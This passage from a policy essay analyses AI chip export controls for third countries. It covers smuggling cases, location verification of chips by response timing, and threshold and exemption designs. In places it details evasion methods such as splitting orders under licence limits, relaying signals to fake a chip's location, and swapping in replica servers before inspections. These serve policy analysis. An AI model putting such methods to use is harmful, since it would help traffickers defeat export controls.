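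| Pasadena and El Monte defendants | Forwarding through Malaysia and Singapore | Charged August 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | Forwarding through Malaysia and Singapore, with false end users | Owner arrested October 2026 |
| Singapore server purchases, including the 917 | Place of purchase; some servers sent on to Malaysia | Executives charged from February 2025 |
| Megaspeed | Buyer for servers that allegedly went to China | Three individuals indicted in New York; inquiries in Singapore and Malaysia |
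| Data centres renting to Chinese companies | Remote access | Generally lawful before November 2026; licence now needed above the threshold |

The term "forwarding" is deliberately vague because it is unclear from the accounts of the two Californian cases whether the goods entered Malaysia's or Singapore's customs territory.

When customers use chips remotely, the data centre is even more visible than SCOPE's factory, with a large building, a power contract and a registered owner. But the customer's identity, which is what matters to an export control officer, appears only in contracts, payments and network logs, as with a broker. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49 per cent, so for now its rules on this are stricter than Malaysia's.

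Park (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that on 12 November Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing across South-East Asia and considered Malaysia especially exposed. Banks had already paused about half of the financing for planned Malaysian data centres by the time the American rule appeared.

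The American threshold is also hard for operators to apply. The rule covers Chinese companies that rent through a reseller in a third country, but an operator sees only its own customer. It has to ask who owns that customer and whom the customer serves, and it may have no good way to check the answers. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at all of them, and none of the operators would know about the other rentals.

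## Should states without an AI chip industry be exempt?

Before 2004, the nuclear supplier clubs assumed that a country with no nuclear industry had little that needed export controls, and the Khan network did much of its business in countries the clubs had left out. A government whose country makes no AI chips can now argue for an exemption on the same grounds. The Khan case is evidence against that argument to the extent that the AI chip trade resembles the nuclear trade.

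### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear smuggling and chip smuggling are most alike in what a middleman needs. Tahir needed a busy port, a bank, a company name for the invoices and officials with no reason to open his crates. Dubai could offer all of these without a nuclear industry. Someone moving servers to China needs much the same things. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reports that the servers seized in June had passed through the free commercial zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport without the necessary permits. This did not depend on whether Malaysia had a chip factory.

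Having no AI chip industry is therefore a poor reason to exempt a state, but that does not mean every such state needs a full set of controls. Of the 156 UN members outside the Zangger Committee in 2005, only five are on the IAEA's list of countries involved in the Libyan order. A duty on all 156 would have mattered mainly in those five, though nobody could have named them in advance.

In other ways, chips should be easier to control. Few factories can make them, and their memory and production equipment also come from few suppliers. The nearest equivalent to these bottlenecks in the Khan network was the steel rotor, without which Libya could not use the thousands of aluminium parts from Malaysia. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments could track new chips considerably more easily than chips already sold.

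A country through which a few dozen AI chips pass each year is also a much smaller worry than one through which a few dozen centrifuges pass. Even a few centrifuges were valuable because engineers could copy them, and Iran says it took the components of only one or two in 1987. Nobody can start making AI chips from a few dozen stolen ones, and Barnett suggests that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The contrast is not complete, because Libya also wanted 10,000 centrifuges, and a few chips are enough to run a trained model.

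Chips are also easier to identify, because an advanced AI chip has a serial number and a secret cryptographic key that can prove which chip it is. If exporters could use that key to locate each chip, they might not need much help from the countries in between.

### Checking where a chip is

The main method of checking a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with its key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

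Ordinary network delays make this less precise. The checker has to allow for the slowest honest replies, and a smuggler can hide extra distance inside that allowance by relaying messages over fibre from a chip in China. Rajaraman and colleagues give a simple formula:

hidden distance = fibre speed × (cut-off time − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

They measured an allowance of about 39 milliseconds on a simulated ordinary 5G network, which could hide a move of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Kuala Lumpur is only about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China. Their own design, which puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package and uses a faster class of connection, cuts the allowance to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. That would be precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but so far they have tested the design only in simulation.

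The technology that exists in late 2026 is more modest. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Nvidia's current software is optional, and the data centre's operator can switch it off.

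The location check has two gaps that matter especially for third countries. A chip can respond only when it is installed and connected, so the check cannot track it during shipping or storage. No landmark could have reached the servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, because they were in transit. The check also cannot identify the customer, so a chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents would pass every time because it is in Johor.

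Inspectors can fill some of the gaps, though not always reliably. A serial-number sticker is much easier to fake than a signed reply from a working chip. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the New York indictment alleges that the defendants set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already on their way to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

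A cheaper option is to ask owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had secretly disposed of a fifth of its chips, the probability that ten requests would include at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The burden should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. But the scheme needs a register of who owns which chip, and foreign governments would have to cooperate for it to cover re-exports.

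American law does not yet require any of this, but the Chip Security Act would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Congress was considering including it in the annual defence act. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

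Even if the bill passes, chips may not get location checks. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text also accepts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism and lets the Commerce Department choose. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Anyone designing rules for third countries now should probably assume that most chips in circulation cannot yet be located remotely.

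### Full duties for every state

There are at least four ways to decide what a state without a chip industry should have to do. All of them concern exemptions from the state's own obligations, so an exporting country could still require a licence for sales to that state.

The most demanding option is to copy Resolution 1540 and require every state to control the export, transit, transshipment, re-export and brokering of AI chips. The best argument for it is that nobody can reliably predict where the next hub will be. Few people in 2000 would have thought to watch Shah Alam. If traffickers move when one country tightens its rules, as some of Iran's buyers did, a universal duty leaves them fewer places to go. It also spares governments the embarrassment of being singled out.

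Without an exemption, the burden would fall most heavily on the states with the least need for controls. Each would need a law, a control list that keeps up with new chips, licensing staff and trained customs officers. A poor country might go years without receiving a license application, and its few capable investigators might do more good working on smuggled medicines or weapons. Malaysia was richer than most and had American help, but it still took six years after Resolution 1540 to pass its export control law. Many poorer states would probably pass a law and not enforce it, which could be worse than an open exemption if exporters took the law as a sign of real oversight.

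In a 2006 article on Resolution 1540, the analyst Peter Crail accepted that the resolution asked for more than many governments could manage at once. He argued for a risk-based approach that starts with the most important measures and places. For chips, that would mean helping Malaysia inspect its free zones before helping Chad write a licensing manual.

Crail's approach keeps the duty on every state but addresses the riskiest states first. For a state at the bottom of the list, this may feel much like an exemption, since its turn may never come. But if a smuggler does arrive, other governments can ask the state to act on an obligation it already has. The approach depends on someone ranking the risks, and a ranking based on known cases will tend to understate the risk in places where nobody has looked.

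### Full exemption

Exempting states without an AI chip industry would leave enforcement to the countries that design, make and sell the chips. This is more plausible for chips than it was for centrifuges, because there are few factories to watch and American re-export rules already apply to a foreign company that sends a controlled chip from Malaysia to China. Barnett thinks governments could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, provided those states did not acquire too many chips.

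It could also be cheap. If a minimal licensing office cost $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, 150 of them would cost $15 million a year, more than the highest estimate for running the landmark servers. Chipmakers would pay for the servers, but poor governments would pay for much of the rest.

However, American law often depends on help from the country where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking chips that pass through a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation, because it requires access to company records and perhaps inspections. Criminal cases can also require extradition. American agents caught Karni because he took a skiing holiday in Colorado, but enforcement can't rely on suspects travelling to the United States. A fully exempt state could have no legal power to hold a suspicious crate, even if a foreign government supplied the container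 number.

An exemption could also leave the state worse off if suppliers became nervous about selling to it. A week after the American rule of November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Malaysia's controls did not protect its buyers, although it had required export permits for AI chips since 2025. But a government with no controls would have had even less to offer in a negotiation.

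### An exemption for small quantities

A third design would exempt states that have only a few chips, since large numbers matter most. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power under an international system, but that this would probably not stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

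Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for such an exemption. From the 1970s, the IAEA agreed on a Small Quantities Protocol with many states that had little or no nuclear material. A state qualified if it stayed below fixed limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The protocol suspended most of the detailed safeguards rules, so the state did not have to send the IAEA an opening inventory and the IAEA did not carry out its normal inspections there. A state that built a reactor did not have to tell the agency until six months before nuclear material arrived.

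The small quantities protocol saved states and the IAEA a good deal of pointless work, but it also removed the reports and visits that could have shown whether a state still qualified. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system. It kept the protocol but withdrew it from states that had a nuclear facility or planned one. The others would have to send an initial report, give notice as soon as they decided to build a facility, and allow inspections.

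The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each had to agree to the change, and most eventually did. The board had approved Saudi Arabia's protocol in its old form only three months before the reform, and Saudi Arabia kept it until 2024.

The protocol's history suggests that exempting states with small holdings can work, but only if they keep providing the information that shows their holdings are still small. Requiring this information from the start is much easier than adding the requirement later. The protocol is a limited precedent, though, because it counted the nuclear material a state held, and Tahir's aluminium parts contained none. A chip threshold based on a country's holdings could similarly miss servers that pass through its airport in three days.

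Another difficulty is distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider excluding data centres with few chips from monitoring, but warn that groups of, for example, 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A treaty banning such runs would give anyone planning to cheat a reason to spread the work across small data centres. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their size limit, but a lower limit would mean more monitoring and fewer exemptions.

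### Splitting an order of 917 servers

A threshold also gives buyers a reason to split their orders. The American rule of January 2025 contained an allowance for small orders, which can be tested using the 917 servers in the Singapore fraud case. If each server held eight H100s, there would be 7,336 chips in total. Public accounts do not give the actual number or model of the chips, and nobody has alleged that the buyers used the allowance.

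The yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP for each buyer, or about 1,700 chips, would have covered 212 complete servers.

| Number of buyers | Largest order, in servers | Chips in that order | TPP, in millions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 917 | 7,336 | 115.9 | No |
| 4 | 230 | 1,840 | 29.1 | No |
| 5 | 184 | 1,472 | 23.3 | Yes |

Five buyers could therefore have received all the servers without a licence. Three would have been enough if they had ordered half in December and half in January, because the limit reset each year. Small orders did not count towards the ordinary national quota, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives as 790 million TPP. The servers would otherwise have used about 15 per cent of it.

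The rule had some safeguards against this. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so five subsidiaries of one group shared a single allowance. The five buyers therefore needed to have, or appear to have, separate owners. Each also had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days. The allowance did not cover later transfers within the country, and according to *New BIS License Type C75*, an official notice to exporters, it did not cover sales through distributors either.

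Exporters also had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is just over 25 servers. A buyer of 184 servers could have stayed below that threshold by splitting the order into eight deliveries, although the certificates would still have reached BIS. An official with all five certificates might have noticed a shared address. If the buyers had used different addresses and nominee owners, the official would have needed information from the local company registry, and probably a visit to see where the servers went.

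The official reason for the allowance was that such quantities were "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". That is true of 1,472 chips, but less clearly true of 7,336 in one building, and it is false if the method works several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the 2025 rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no record of how well these safeguards would have worked.

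### Duties that follow the function

The remaining design ignores what a country makes or holds and asks what services it offers. A short list of duties might look like this:

- A state with an international port, cargo airport or free zone requires permits for controlled chips passing through, and gives customs the power to open and hold shipments.
- A state that registers companies for foreigners records their real owners, keeps a register of firms that broker chip sales, and answers other governments' questions within a fixed time.
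- A state with large data centres requires them to report how many advanced chips they have and which customers rent a large share.
- Every state names a contact point, declares each year which of these functions it has, and can hold a shipment for a few days after a specific warning.

These duties are attractive because each corresponds to a method smugglers have used. The first would have covered Tahir's containers in Dubai, and the second would help with the five buyers. The yearly declaration is meant to avoid the weakness of the original Small Quantities Protocol by letting other governments see when a state's position changes.

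Parts of this already exist. Malaysia's permit rule for American chips is close to the first duty, and it gave customs grounds to seize 102 servers in 2026. Fortune reports that Malaysia introduced the rule under American pressure, so it did not arise from an international duty. The American rule of November 2026 also contains a functional test, because it applies to data centres "wherever located" that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

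The design would be hard to run. A state can take on a new function quickly, as when SCOPE went from a business plan to a working factory in about a year. Governments would argue about what counts as a large data centre or a free zone, and a state could understate its role in the yearly declaration. Recording real owners is also difficult, because a nominee can sign a form as easily as a false end user can. The scheme would need outside checks, probably by the same sort of small, underfunded office that has struggled with Resolution 1540.

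### Three imaginary states

Three hypothetical countries illustrate the differences. The first is landlocked and poor, with little trade and no large data centres. The second has a major port and several free zones. Few goods pass through the third, but it registers thousands of companies for foreign owners.

| Design | Landlocked state | Port state | Company-registration centre |
|---|---|---|---|
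| Full duties | Runs a licensing office with almost nothing to license | Controls its port, re-exporters and brokers | Controls brokers, but also pays for port controls it hardly needs |
| Full exemption | Saves money at little immediate risk | May have no power to hold a suspicious crate | Can leave owners and brokers hidden |
| Small-quantity exemption | Exempt | Exempt if its own data centres are small | Exempt |
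| Duties by function | Contact point, yearly declaration and power to hold goods | Adds permits and inspections in ports and free zones | Adds ownership records and a register of brokers |

The small-quantity exemption gives the oddest results because it correctly exempts the landlocked state but can also exempt the port state and the registration centre, the two countries most useful to a smuggler. If the chips that pass through each year were counted along with those that stay, the port state would no longer qualify. The registration centre still would, because companies registered there can buy servers that ship directly from Taiwan to another country.

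Full duties would cover the port state well, and it can probably afford them. For the landlocked state they look wasteful. But being landlocked protects less against chip smuggling than it did against shipments of heavy machinery, because an eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms and a large cargo aircraft could carry several hundred. If customs elsewhere became stricter, smugglers might start using a quiet airport with a new free zone. This is the main reason to keep the yearly declaration and the power to hold goods even for states that seem irrelevant.

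The functional design asks less of a registration centre than full duties would, but it rightly focuses on who owns the companies registered there. It would be unpopular with the country's government, because secrecy may be part of what the country sells. The government might strongly resist a law about company owners, even if it would happily pass one about chips it never sees.

Assigning duties by function seems the best of the four options on these examples, mostly because it puts the work where the opportunities are. This depends on the yearly declarations being roughly honest. If they were not, it would be safer to give every state full duties and follow Crail's order of priorities, since no state could then escape an obligation by misdescribing itself.

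### Who sets the terms

Many governments would object to all of this as illegitimate. A few countries make the chips, and the United States decides who may buy them. Harald Müller compared the nuclear supplier rules to taxation without representation, and the comparison also applies here, because states that had no part in writing the rules would pay to enforce them, partly to preserve another country's lead in AI.

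These states have recent grounds for complaint. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) observes that the American rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five countries. A functional test would be easier to defend, because a government could see why it applied and what would have to change. A fair test would also have to apply to rich places such as Rotterdam, a major port, and the American state of Delaware, which registers a great many companies. If Washington exempted Delaware, small island states could reasonably ask why they should open their own registers.

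Money would only partly answer the objection. The countries that benefit most from chip controls could pay for scanners, registers and training in poorer countries, and could offer easier access to chips in return for working controls. Malaysia's 2010 law followed roughly this kind of bargain, and the promise of access may be worth more to governments now that data centres attract so much investment.

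A treaty would give other states a say. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide chip register, records of each chip's movements and checks on buyers, so that governments could halt dangerous training runs. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

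These proposals focus on chips, factories and large computing sites, so a state with none of them has a less obvious reason to join. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in fewer places makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part, which is a good reason to leave some states out. But they also say that their inspection method depends on preventing chip smuggling, which would require the participation of states whose ports and companies smugglers use.

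Technology will not remove that need soon. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters inside the chip that record how much computing it does, were the least developed. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Until then, a treaty would rely heavily on inspectors, customs officers and company records, much as nuclear controls do.

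The NPT also contains very little about other countries' goods passing through a port or about sales arranged by a broker, so a chip agreement copied closely from it would need to add obligations covering both.
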